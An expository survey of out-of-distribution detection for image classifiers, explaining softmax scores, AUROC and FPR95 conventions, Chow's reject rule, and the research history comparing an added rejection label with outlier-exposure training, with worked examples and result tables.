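# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with an extra rejection label

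## Known classes, outliers, scores and thresholds

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from the data used to train a machine-learning model. The problem is most serious for classifiers, which give every input one label from a fixed list. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model that recognises certain skin lesions. In a clinic, it may receive an image of another skin condition, or of skin with no lesion, for which every label on its list is wrong. One remedy is to add a label meaning "none of these".

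### Logits and the softmax

A neural network for K classes turns an input x into K numbers, one per class. These raw outputs are the logits, f_1 to f_K, and a higher logit counts in favour of its class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each one and divides by the total:

p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K))

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and the network produces the logits 2, 1 and 0 for a photograph. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network predicts "cat".

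Now suppose a photograph of a teapot produces the logits −8, −9 and −10. All three are very low, but the gaps between them are the same as before, so the common factor cancels in the division and the softmax again gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on how the K classes compare with one another. They also have to add up to one, so some class always receives at least 1/K, and no combination of them means "none of these". An even split comes closest, but it is already the right answer for a blurred animal that could as well be a cat as a dog.

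Training also doesn't push the network towards equal probabilities on teapots, because ordinary training raises the probability of the correct label on examples of the K classes and includes no teapots. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-dog classifier shown an airplane. If the airplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may label it with high confidence, though it looks like neither. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the most probable digit had an average probability of 91%.

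### In-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the distribution of the K known classes, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work, so in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, they define a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the ID distribution has practically none. Pictures of cars are OOD for a classifier of animals. A blurred photograph of a dog is less obvious, because its pixels are unusual but "dog" is still the right label. Zhang and colleagues count it as ID. The OOD inputs that matter for a rejection label are those whose true class is none of the K.

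Some OOD inputs are much harder to detect than others. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has ten classes, including automobiles and trucks. CIFAR-100 has a hundred other classes, including "pickup truck" (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018, *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*). For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is near OOD because its classes are different but its pictures are similar in subject and look. SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs, is far OOD because it differs in both. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) uses the same two pairs to draw this distinction, and suggests that near OOD may be more dangerous. For example, a diagnostic system that mistakes a new disease for a familiar one could lead to a fatal choice of treatment.

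Zhang and colleagues put CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of 200 kinds of object) in the near group for CIFAR-10, and SVHN, handwritten digits, textures and scenes in the far group. They had to remove 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with CIFAR classes. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the same groups. For ImageNet, with its thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets by how well existing detectors did on them instead of by meaning. "Far" therefore means little more than "easy" for ImageNet, and detectors should be expected to do better on the far group.

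An OOD input is also different from an ID input that the network misclassifies. When the network calls a dog a cat, the correct label was among its options, whereas the teapot had no correct label. Hendrycks and Gimpel treat these as two separate problems. Their CIFAR-10 classifier gave its wrong answers an average probability of 80%, and its answers on OOD images an average of 74%. A detector built on that probability will reject some of both without telling them apart. Uncertainty about which label is right is also different from uncertainty about whether any label is right. Li and colleagues found that networks were markedly less certain about ImageNet photographs to which several labels apply than about other ID images, even though these photographs are ordinary members of the ID distribution.

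### Scores, thresholds and two measures

Nearly every detector computes a single score S(x) for an input x and compares it with a threshold τ. If higher scores mean that an input looks more in-distribution, the detector accepts x when S(x) ≥ τ and rejects it otherwise. An accepted input then receives one of the K class labels. Two scores are very common. Softmax confidence is the largest of the K class probabilities. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the K logits and, unlike softmax confidence, falls when all the logits fall together. Some authors, including Zhang and colleagues, reverse the scale so that a high score means OOD. This makes no substantive difference, but it is easy to misread a formula if you overlook it.

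Raising the threshold τ rejects more OOD inputs but also more ID inputs. Researchers therefore use two standard measures that do not depend on a particular choice of τ. To calculate both in a small example, suppose five ID inputs score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, and five OOD inputs score 0.85, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals this probability. The five ID and five OOD inputs form 25 pairs. The ID inputs at 0.95 and 0.90 score higher than all five OOD inputs, which gives 10 pairs. Those at 0.80 and 0.70 each score higher than every OOD input except the one at 0.85, which adds 8. The ID input at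 0.40 scores higher than three OOD inputs and ties with one, which adds 3.5. The total is 21.5 out of 25, an AUROC of 0.86. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Li and colleagues trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and tested it on dogs. A score based on how far the network's internal features lay from those of the training images had an AUROC of 0.537, close to guessing.

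FPR95 instead fixes the threshold τ so that the detector catches 95% of the positives, and it is the percentage of negatives that the detector then wrongly counts as positive. *In or Out?* (2023) treats ID as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the percentage of OOD inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. Under this convention, with only five ID inputs, reaching 95% means accepting all five, so τ is 0.40. Two of the five OOD inputs score at least 0.40, so FPR95 is 40%. With the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the 500 lowest-scoring images can fall below the threshold.

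Neither measure changes if every score S(x) is replaced by φ(S(x)), where φ is a strictly increasing function. Squaring these ten scores or taking their logarithms are examples. The inputs keep the same order and the same ties, and AUROC depends only on these, so it stays at 0.86. FPR95 also stays the same, because the threshold τ becomes φ(τ) and the same inputs lie at or above it. Rounding the ten scores to 0 or 1 is not strictly increasing. It never reverses the order of a pair, but it creates new ties, and AUROC drops to 0.80.

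Bitterwolf and colleagues also prove the converse, that two scores have the same AUROC for every possible pair of ID and OOD distributions only if one is a strictly increasing function of the other. If two scores rank some pair of inputs differently, their AUROCs differ when one input makes up the whole ID distribution and the other the whole OOD distribution. A probability p, its logarithm and its log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), therefore all make the same detector under these measures, and two papers can publish quite different formulas for the same method.

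AUROC ignores the size of the gap between ID and OOD scores. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated several detectors, some with a wide gap and some with almost none, and showed that they all got the same AUROC as long as their scores were in the same order. The gap matters a good deal to anyone who has to choose a threshold and keep using it.

### Two conventions for FPR95

The calculation above took ID as the positive class. If OOD is the positive class instead, FPR95 is the percentage of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the same ten scores, catching all five OOD inputs requires a threshold just above 0.85. This threshold also rejects the ID inputs at 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, so FPR95 is 60%.

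The choice can even reverse the ranking of two detectors. In the table, detector A is the one from the example above. Detector B gives the OOD inputs the same scores as A does, but gives the ID inputs different scores.

| Detector | ID scores | OOD scores | AUROC | FPR95, ID positive | FPR95, OOD positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 | 0.85, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.86 | 40% | 60% |
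| B | 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.15 | 0.85, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.84 | 80% | 20% |

A single low-scoring ID input makes detector B's result much worse under one convention but barely changes it under the other. AUROC does not depend on the convention. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that it stays the same if you swap the positive class and reverse the sign of the scores.

FPR95 figures for networks with a reject label are not always comparable, because papers differ on which class counts as positive. In *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) trained a CIFAR-10 network with a reject label and reported an FPR95 of 2.0% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They treated OOD inputs as positive, so 2.0% is the share of CIFAR-10 images rejected when the detector catches 95% of the house numbers. Bitterwolf and colleagues used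 the same network design, thresholded the same probability and reported 2.36%. They treated ID inputs as positive, so their figure is the share of house numbers accepted when the detector accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images. Converting one figure into the other requires the underlying scores.

Papers often disagree about whether ID or OOD is the positive class. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) took ID as positive in *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues switched to OOD for version 1.5. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, calls OOD the positive class but sets the threshold at 95% of ID data. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) gives the two quantities separate names and criticizes papers for citing one another while switching between them without saying so. Both conventions were still in use in 2026. *Enhancing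 Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts the OOD inputs that are accepted, and *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts the ID inputs that are rejected.

A practical reason to prefer ID as the positive class is that the threshold then depends only on ID data, which the builder of a classifier has before any unknown inputs appear. With OOD as positive, the threshold changes with each OOD test set. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to this because a deployed system needs one threshold for all its inputs. They would set it on ID data, or on a separate set of OOD examples kept out of the final test.

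### Training with outliers and without

The most fundamental difference among methods is whether they use only ID data or also train on outliers, which are inputs from outside the K classes that stand in for the unknown OOD inputs to come. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, considered training on outliers unpromising because there are infinitely many possible OOD inputs, and a network that had to cover them all might need to be exceedingly large. Hendrycks and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks to assign equal probability to every class on a large and varied collection of web images, then tested them on kinds of OOD input absent from that collection. Average FPR95, with OOD as positive, fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. Outliers can therefore help without closely resembling the eventual OOD inputs, but they don't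 always help. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that the same kind of training raised AUROC for near OOD from 83.34% to 84.84% but lowered it for far OOD from 90.13% to 89.02%.

A fair test of such a method must use different classes for the training outliers and the test inputs. Otherwise the network has already trained on labelled examples of the classes it is tested on, and Zhang and colleagues concede that the first version of OpenOOD let this happen. Liang and colleagues' method falls between the two groups. They never trained their network on outliers, but they tuned their detector's settings on 1,000 images from each OOD test source, many more than a deployed system would have.

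A reject label adds a (K+1)th logit to the network, so the softmax divides probability among the K known classes and "none of these". The network is usually trained to assign high probability to this label using outliers labelled K+1. The classifier rejects an input when the reject label has the largest logit or when its probability passes a threshold.

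## From reject rules to the first added classes, 1957 to 2019

Letting a classifier decline to answer predates out-of-distribution detection. The idea comes from character recognition, where misreading a digit on an envelope is usually worse than handing the envelope to a clerk. C. K. Chow published a reject rule for character recognition machines in 1957, and Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed how the error rate and the reject rate depend on each other.

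### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing, and a rejection costs d, a number between 0 and 1. Let P(k|x) be the true probability that input x belongs to class k. A classifier that answers k is wrong with probability 1 − P(k|x), so this is also the expected cost of the answer. The cheapest answer is the most probable class, and it costs 1 − max P(k|x). A rejection costs d for any x. The classifier should therefore reject when 1 − max P(k|x) > d, which is the same as

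max P(k|x) < 1 − d

Let d be the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. If having a clerk read a rejected digit costs a fifth as much as misreading it, d is 0.2, and the machine should reject every digit whose largest class probability is below 0.8. With K classes, the largest probability is at least 1/K, so with ten digits the machine should never reject when d is above 0.9.

The rule rejects the inputs most likely to be misclassified, so no other rule with the same error rate rejects fewer inputs. Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the reject rate alone. When the threshold d falls from 0.21 to 0.20, the newly rejected inputs are those with an error probability between 0.20 and 0.21. If they make up 1% of all inputs, the error rate drops by about 0.2 percentage points. Adding up such steps gives the error rate at every threshold without labeled test inputs.

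Chow's rule assumes that the true probabilities are known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of remote-sensing images, showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between misclassifications and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

Even with perfect probabilities, Chow's rule fails for unseen classes. It accepts inputs far beyond the known classes because P(k|x) is calculated on the assumption that x belongs to one of the K classes. Suppose two classes are equally common, and a single measurement x is normally distributed around −1 in the first and +1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Bayes' rule then gives the second class the probability 1/(1 + exp(−2x)). At x = 0, midway between the classes, this is 0.5, and the classifier rejects for any d below 0.5. At x = 10, nine standard deviations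 from the centre of the nearer class, it is 0.999999998, and the classifier accepts for practically any d. Such a value is extremely unlikely in either class, but it is so much less unlikely in the second that the second class gets nearly all the probability.

If we knew how often unknown inputs arrive and how they are distributed, "unknown" would be class K+1, and the same reasoning about losses would apply to it. In practice nobody knows this, and a reject label trained on outliers uses examples in place of that distribution. The disputes of the following decades were largely about whether the examples are good enough.

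### Rubbish and background classes

Researchers at Bell Labs and elsewhere met the problem early, in reading the mail. Denker, Gardner and colleagues (1988), in *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, built a system that rejected a small percentage of real zip-code digits as unclassifiable and made very few errors on the rest. In 1990 Matan and colleagues gave a digit recogniser an output for "none of the above". Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, describe it as a constant α that joins the K logits in the softmax:

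p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(α) + exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K))

With α = 0, the extra output has a probability of 0.08 for a photograph with the logits 2, 1 and 0, and 0.9995 for a teapot with the logits −8, −9 and −10. An ordinary softmax gives both inputs the same class probabilities. Since α is fixed, the extra output's probability depends on the K logits only through the sum of their exponentials, the same quantity as in the energy score. Training requires no outliers. The loss is high whenever the correct logit is not above α, so the network learns to produce large logits for real digits, but nothing in this training makes the logits small for other inputs.

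*Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"* (Bromley and Denker, 1993) tried the obvious remedy of training on non-digits. Object detectors later made the extra class routine. A detector proposes many regions of a picture, and its classifier has a "background" label for the majority that contain nothing of interest. Dhamija and colleagues knew of no formal test of whether such a label also works on kinds of input that were absent from training. The usual detection benchmarks could not test this, because their training and test pictures contain much the same background.

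### Softmax confidence

Later work compared the extra label with Hendrycks and Gimpel's method, which thresholds softmax confidence. This amounts to Chow's rule with a network's estimates in place of the true probabilities. The method detected unseen classes surprisingly well, though Chow's argument gives no reason to expect this. Against a mixture of scene photographs and random noise, AUROC was 96% for a CIFAR-10 network and 90% for a CIFAR-100 network. It was much lower when the unknown inputs resembled the known ones: 75% for a newsgroup classifier given posts from five unfamiliar newsgroups, and 61% for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs.

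The method's weakness is overconfidence. The digit classifier was very confident on random noise, but its confidence scores still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits tended to score even higher. The scores were useful for ranking inputs but too inaccurate as probabilities to be taken at face value when setting the threshold. Confidence also didn't fall steadily as inputs became stranger. The CIFAR-100 network's average confidence was 56% on scene photographs and 77% on pure noise.

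Liang and colleagues' detector, ODIN, changes how the confidence score is calculated without changing the trained network. It divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the probability of the predicted class. The score is the softmax confidence after both changes. The alternative is to change the training, as the extra label's main competitor does.

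### Lee's test of the extra label

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, kept the K outputs and trained the network to spread its probability evenly over them on outliers. Their confidence loss is

average of −log p_y over ID inputs + β × average of KL(U‖p) over outliers

Here y is the correct class, β is a weight, and KL(U‖p) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the uniform distribution U:

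KL(U‖p) = −(log p_1 + … + log p_K)/K − log K

It is zero when every class gets probability 1/K, and 0.31 when three classes get 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. After training, softmax confidence should be low on outliers and high on ID inputs.

In an appendix they compared this with the more direct approach of an added class. The (K+1)-class loss is

average of −log p_y over ID inputs + average of −log p_(K+1) over outliers

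The first term lowers the reject probability on in-distribution inputs, because probability given to the correct class has to come from the other labels. The second term raises the reject probability on outliers. The score is 1 − p_(K+1).

Lee and colleagues trained a 13-layer image network with each loss, using CIFAR-10 for the known classes and SVHN house numbers as the training outliers. (The appendix text reverses these, but its results match those of the CIFAR-10 network elsewhere in the paper.) They tested the network on house numbers and on three kinds of input that were not used in training. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs. The table gives AUROC, with ordinary training for comparison.

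| OOD test set | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Reject label | Confidence loss, with ODIN | Reject label, with ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (used in training) | 46.6% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 39.6% | 31.8% | 5.2% | 70.6% | 47.3% |
| LSUN | 40.7% | 34.8% | 5.6% | 73.1% | 48.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 10.2% | 14.1% | 0.1% | 68.3% | 28.3% |

Both losses solved the problem for house numbers, the outliers used in training, but the reject label failed completely on other unfamiliar inputs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it rejected none of these other inputs, while the confidence loss rejected between 3.3% and 10.5% of them. The reject label also gave slightly lower classification accuracy, at 79.61% against 80.56%. Lee and colleagues attributed the failure to overfitting to the training outliers. This is plausible, because a network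 trained only to separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs can learn to recognise house numbers, which would not help it reject scenes or noise.

The very low AUROCs need some caution. An AUROC of 5.2% would mean that Tiny ImageNet pictures almost always looked more in-distribution than CIFAR-10 pictures. Lee and colleagues also give the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of accepted inputs that are ID against the share of ID inputs accepted. For the same test it is 50.7%, about what guessing gives with 10,000 ID and 10,000 OOD pictures. The two figures are inconsistent, because an AUROC of 5.2% on equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs limits the area under the precision-recall curve to about 36%. One possible cause is that most scores in both sets rounded to exactly 1 and the AUROC calculation gave no credit for ties. In that case, the label did about as well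 as guessing on these inputs.

The outliers were also poor, because house numbers are a single, narrow kind of picture. The confidence loss did poorly with them too, and was worse than ordinary training on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN. When the network instead classified house numbers and used CIFAR-10 as outliers, the confidence loss reached at least 99.9% on all four test sets. Lee and colleagues published no result for the reject label in this easier setting. Their experiment shows that the reject label did worse than the confidence loss when the outliers were house numbers, but it doesn't show that an extra label overfits in general.

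Lee and colleagues tried to generate better outliers with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator to make images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. They added a term that favours images on which the classifier's prediction is close to uniform, so that the generator would produce images at the edge of the ID data. Training on these images with the confidence loss raised the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC to 66.8% on SVHN, 72.0% on Tiny ImageNet and 75.1% on LSUN.

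### One region for all unknowns

Dhamija and colleagues objected to the extra class on different grounds. A network's last layer computes the logits from a list of numbers called features. They argued that to give every outlier the same label, the network has to move all outliers into one region of the feature space, even those that resemble a known class. Their Entropic Open-Set loss instead trains the network to give the K classes equal probabilities on outliers. Its outlier term differs from Lee's KL divergence only by the constant log K, so it trains the network in the same direction.

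They trained a network with only two features, so that the features could be plotted on a plane, using handwritten digits as the known classes and handwritten Latin letters as outliers. They then tested it on characters from another script, Devanagari. In the plot, each digit forms a lobe that points away from the origin. When the network had a background class, most Devanagari characters fell into the background region. Many others landed near the origin, and many landed far out among the digits, where the network assigned a high probability to some digit.

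The objection is weaker than it sounds, because training for equal probabilities also forces the outliers together. In a two-feature network for ten classes, without constant terms in the last layer, all ten logits are normally equal only at the origin. The two methods differ in where they put the outliers. Dhamija and colleagues had noticed that unknown inputs tend to produce short feature vectors even after ordinary training, with an average length of 32 against 95 for digits. A loss that sends outliers to the origin therefore reinforces an existing tendency, whereas a background class needs a new region beside the digits. Their second loss, Objectosphere, uses this tendency directly by penalising long feature vectors on outliers and short ones on known inputs.

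They measured the share of known inputs that the network accepts and classifies correctly when it accepts only a given share of unknown inputs. For the background class, they scored an input by its largest known-class probability in the (K+1)-way softmax, whereas Lee and colleagues had used 1 − p_(K+1). A second experiment used a larger network with 1,024 features, and took CIFAR-10 as the known classes and half of the CIFAR-100 superclasses as outliers. The table gives the share of known inputs accepted and classified correctly when the network accepts 1% of the unknown inputs.

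| Training | Devanagari, 2 features | SVHN, 1,024 features | Other half of CIFAR-100, 1,024 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 7.8% | 46.0% | 23.4% |
| Background class | 75.3% | 48.0% | 34.3% |
| Entropic Open-Set | 95.8% | 42.8% | 35.0% |
| Objectosphere | 96.6% | 50.7% | 36.0% |

The background class does far worse than the Entropic Open-Set loss with two features, but with 1,024 it matches that loss on unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes and beats it on house numbers (SVHN), where it also led at the three other rates that Dhamija and colleagues tested. An eleventh region fits beside those of the ten digits much more easily in 1,024 dimensions than in a plane. The best results on the larger network, at 54.5% on SVHN and 43.3% on CIFAR-100, came from Objectosphere with the softmax probability multiplied by the length of the feature vector. These results are stronger evidence for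 using feature length than against adding a class.

The choice of outliers also mattered. The two-feature network learned to reject CIFAR photographs when it used letters as outliers, but it did not learn to reject letters when it used the photographs. Letters resemble digits, so a network that learns to separate the two draws a much tighter boundary around the digits.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues used the same penalty, with a weight of 0.5 for images, and called the method outlier exposure. They changed the source of the outliers, replacing house numbers or generated images with web images from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection, after removing the pictures that also appear in CIFAR. For larger photographs, they used the roughly 22,000 classes of the full ImageNet collection, minus those in the standard thousand-class version. They fine-tuned networks already trained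 on their K classes, in most cases for ten passes over the ID data.

The method also improved detection on datasets other than CIFAR-10. With OOD as the positive class, average FPR95 fell from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100, from 66.3% to 14.0% for Tiny ImageNet, and from 63.5% to 28.2% for Places365, a collection of 365 kinds of scene. The method did little for unknown inputs that were very close to the known classes. When the Places365 network was tested on 69 other kinds of scene, FPR95 was 87.3% without the method and 87.5% with it.

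The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 network that used ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 78.5%, with OOD as positive. Thirty classes raised this to 85.1%, and fifty only to 85.3%. With 80 Million Tiny Images as the source, 50,000 pictures did almost as well as the whole collection. ID images with added noise were useless as outliers, because the network quickly memorised the pattern of the noise. Hendrycks and colleagues also reran Lee's GAN method with its default settings and one network for all test sets, whereas Lee and colleagues had tuned a separate network for each. On CIFAR-10, the generated images raised FPR95 from 32.3% to 37.3%, though AUROC improved slightly. Fine-tuning the same network on real web images lowered FPR95 to 11.8%.

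In Lee's test, the reject label had failed with the kind of outliers that Hendrycks and colleagues found to be poor for any method, so the natural next step was to train it on the web images. Hendrycks and colleagues tried a reject class with outlier exposure, but they report the result in only one sentence of their discussion, where they call such classifiers "not as competitive" as those with the usual K outputs. They give no figures, and readers cannot tell from this account how large the difference was, or whether it came from the training or from the way they scored the inputs.

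Outlier exposure became the usual way to train on outliers. Later work showed that a network trained this way also contains an implicit score for telling outliers from in-distribution inputs, which softmax confidence only partly uses.

### The argument for a reject class

*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) gave the main defence of the extra label, which concerns inputs far from all training data. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the network's logits are piecewise linear in the input. If you move away from the data in a straight line, you eventually cross the last bend, after which every logit changes at a constant rate. Suppose the cat logit then rises by 3 per step and the dog logit by 2. If the two start level, they differ by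 10 after ten steps, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 99.995%. In almost every direction one logit rises fastest, so confidence approaches 100%.

The confidence loss can prevent growing confidence far from the data only if at least two logits tie exactly for the fastest growth in every direction, and training on nearby outliers does not ensure such ties. With a reject label, the reject logit only has to rise faster than the others for the network to grow confident in "none of these" instead. Training can satisfy this inequality far more easily than an exact equality. Vernekar and colleagues could not prove that it always will, and they note that the argument does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a limited range.

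They tested the argument on points in a plane, with two round clusters of ID data centred 20 units apart. Everything more than three standard deviations from both centres counted as OOD. When the training outliers lay close around the clusters, the network with the confidence loss was highly confident about many distant test points, whereas the one with the reject label rejected the distant points. When the outliers came from the whole test area, a square 100 units wide, both networks worked and neither was clearly better. In a similar experiment, Lee and colleagues had found that their confidence loss gave low confidence everywhere outside the known classes, using 100 outliers from a smaller square around the clusters. The result evidently depends on how closely the outliers surround the data.

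Vernekar and colleagues also suggested that the label may have done poorly in Lee's test because the generated outliers covered the edge of the ID data badly. In their own experiments, the GAN left much of the edge uncovered. But poor coverage by generated outliers cannot explain Lee's result, because that comparison used real house numbers and no generated images. A similar explanation may still be right, since house numbers do not surround the CIFAR-10 data either.

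Their proposal depended on outliers that surround the data, and later that year they built a method to generate them. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) uses a conditional variational autoencoder as the generator. Its encoder compresses an image of a known class into a few numbers, and its decoder turns these numbers back into an image. Eight numbers are enough for handwritten digits of 784 pixels. The images that the decoder can produce therefore form a thin, curved, eight-dimensional surface within the 784-dimensional space of all images.

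The method generates out-of-distribution images in two ways. The first moves training images off the data surface. At each image, eight directions run along the surface and the other 776 are perpendicular to it. The method adds a small random step in a perpendicular direction, which mostly changes the picture's background. The second stays on the surface but moves to its edge. The method finds the ellipsoid that contains 95% of a class's compressed training images, picks points on the ellipsoid and decodes them into distorted digits. Both kinds of image receive the label K+1, and the network trains with ordinary cross-entropy.

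The results were good on small grey images. With ID as the positive class, a network trained on handwritten digits had an FPR95 of 1.6% on handwritten letters, compared with 31.0% for Lee's method and 25.7% for ODIN. A network trained on clothing and tested on digits had an FPR95 of 4.1%, compared with 87.4% for Lee's method and 70.2% for ODIN. A detector that measures distances between features did even better on that test, at 2.4%. Accuracy on the known classes hardly changed. The advantage over Lee's method and ODIN disappeared when the known and unknown inputs were both digits. A network trained on 0 to 4 and tested on 5 to 9 had an FPR95 of 23.0%, slightly worse than Lee's method at 21.9% and ODIN at 20.4%.

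This comparison can't show whether the extra label was responsible, because the new method differed from Lee's in both its outliers and its loss, and Vernekar and colleagues did not train the confidence loss on their own generated images. They also tested two scores, the reject probability and the largest known-class probability, and published whichever did better, which in most cases was the reject probability. They left datasets of colour photographs such as CIFAR-10 for later work.

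At the end of 2019, most of the published evidence seemed to favour K outputs with uniform predictions on outliers over an added reject label. Even Vernekar and colleagues granted that, with broad outliers, their theory gave no reason to prefer either method, and that the experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues supported the confidence loss. The belief that the reject label overfits rested on one experiment with images of house numbers and one sentence without figures. Nobody had yet published a comparison of the two losses on a large and varied collection of real outliers. In 2021, Thulasidasan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, in favour of the reject label.

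## The trained abstention class and the energy score, 2020 to 2021

The first large gains over outlier exposure came from a network with several reject labels instead of one. In *Self-Supervised Learning for Generalizable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary K-class network, then added five reject outputs (ten when the known classes were those of CIFAR-100) and continued training with five outliers for every ID image. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that Hendrycks and colleagues had used. The data doesn't indicate which reject label an outlier should get, so the procedure assigns one during training. If a reject label already has the highest probability of all the outputs, that label becomes the target. Otherwise, the target is a reject label picked at random. The detector adds up the reject probabilities,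 so it doesn't matter which reject label an input gets.

With OOD as the positive class, the FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 network fell from 14.9% with outlier exposure to 3.1% on textures, from 15.2% to 4.3% on LSUN scenes, and from 8.4% to 3.6% on SVHN house numbers. For a CIFAR-100 network, it fell from 52.6% to 18.2% on house numbers. There was little or no improvement when the unknown classes resembled the known ones. FPR95 fell only from 60.0% to 57.8% when the CIFAR-100 network was tested on CIFAR-10 images, and rose from 26.6% to 30.1% when the CIFAR-10 network was tested on CIFAR-100 images. Part of the gain may come from a weak rerun of outlier exposure. Hendrycks and colleagues had published 4.8% for the same network design on house numbers, not 8.4%.

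Using several reject labels should help if Dhamija and colleagues were right that a single label forces all outliers into one region of the feature space. Mohseni and colleagues tried 14 different numbers of reject labels on CIFAR-10, from 1 to 50, and AUROC had a standard deviation of only 0.31 percentage points. The result for a single label can therefore differ from the average by at most about 1.1 points. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviation over eight settings was 5.4 points. Mohseni and colleagues call the effect of the number of labels mild, which is true of CIFAR-10 but hardly of CIFAR-100. They don't say which settings did badly.

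The source of the outliers mattered more. CIFAR's pictures were drawn from Tiny Images, so outliers taken from Tiny Images came from the same collection as the known classes. When Mohseni and colleagues used shrunken ImageNet pictures as outliers instead, the CIFAR-10 network's average AUROC fell from 97.4% to 90.4%, and the CIFAR-100 network's from 88.2% to 85.0%. Mixing a few ID images into the ImageNet pictures recovered about a point for each network. The good results with Tiny Images are therefore partly due to this shared source, which most real applications won't have unless the builder collects outliers along with the training data.

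### The deep abstaining classifier

Thulasidasan and colleagues went back to a single rejection label. To train what they call a deep abstaining classifier, they labeled 100,000 unlabeled pictures from Tiny Images as K+1 and used ordinary cross-entropy on these and the CIFAR images together. Lee and colleagues had tried the same (K+1)-class loss with house numbers. This loss has no weight on the outlier term to tune, unlike outlier exposure and the loss used by Mohseni and colleagues, who set their weight to 5. The method also needs far fewer outliers than Mohseni and colleagues used in their CIFAR experiments, which went through about 30% of Tiny Images, or some 24 million pictures.

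The trained network computes the reject probability p_(K+1) and rejects an input when

p_(K+1) ≥ δ

The threshold δ depends on how much risk the user will accept. It can be well below one half, so the detector may reject an input even when a known class has a higher probability than the reject label. Chen and colleagues used the same probability in their work on choosing informative outliers. A single pass through the network gives both the class and the score, while ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an input's features lie from the centre of each class, also need gradients with respect to the pixels.

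Thulasidasan and colleagues answered the geometric argument against the label with experiments. The argument is that the reject logit is large only for features that point roughly along the label's weight vector, and unknown inputs could point anywhere. The table compares their network with outlier exposure on the same architecture, with OOD as the positive class. The ± values are standard deviations over five training runs.

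| Known classes | OOD test set | FPR95, outlier exposure | FPR95, reject label | AUROC, outlier exposure | AUROC, reject label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 4.8% | 2.0 ± 0.69% | 98.4% | 99.46% |
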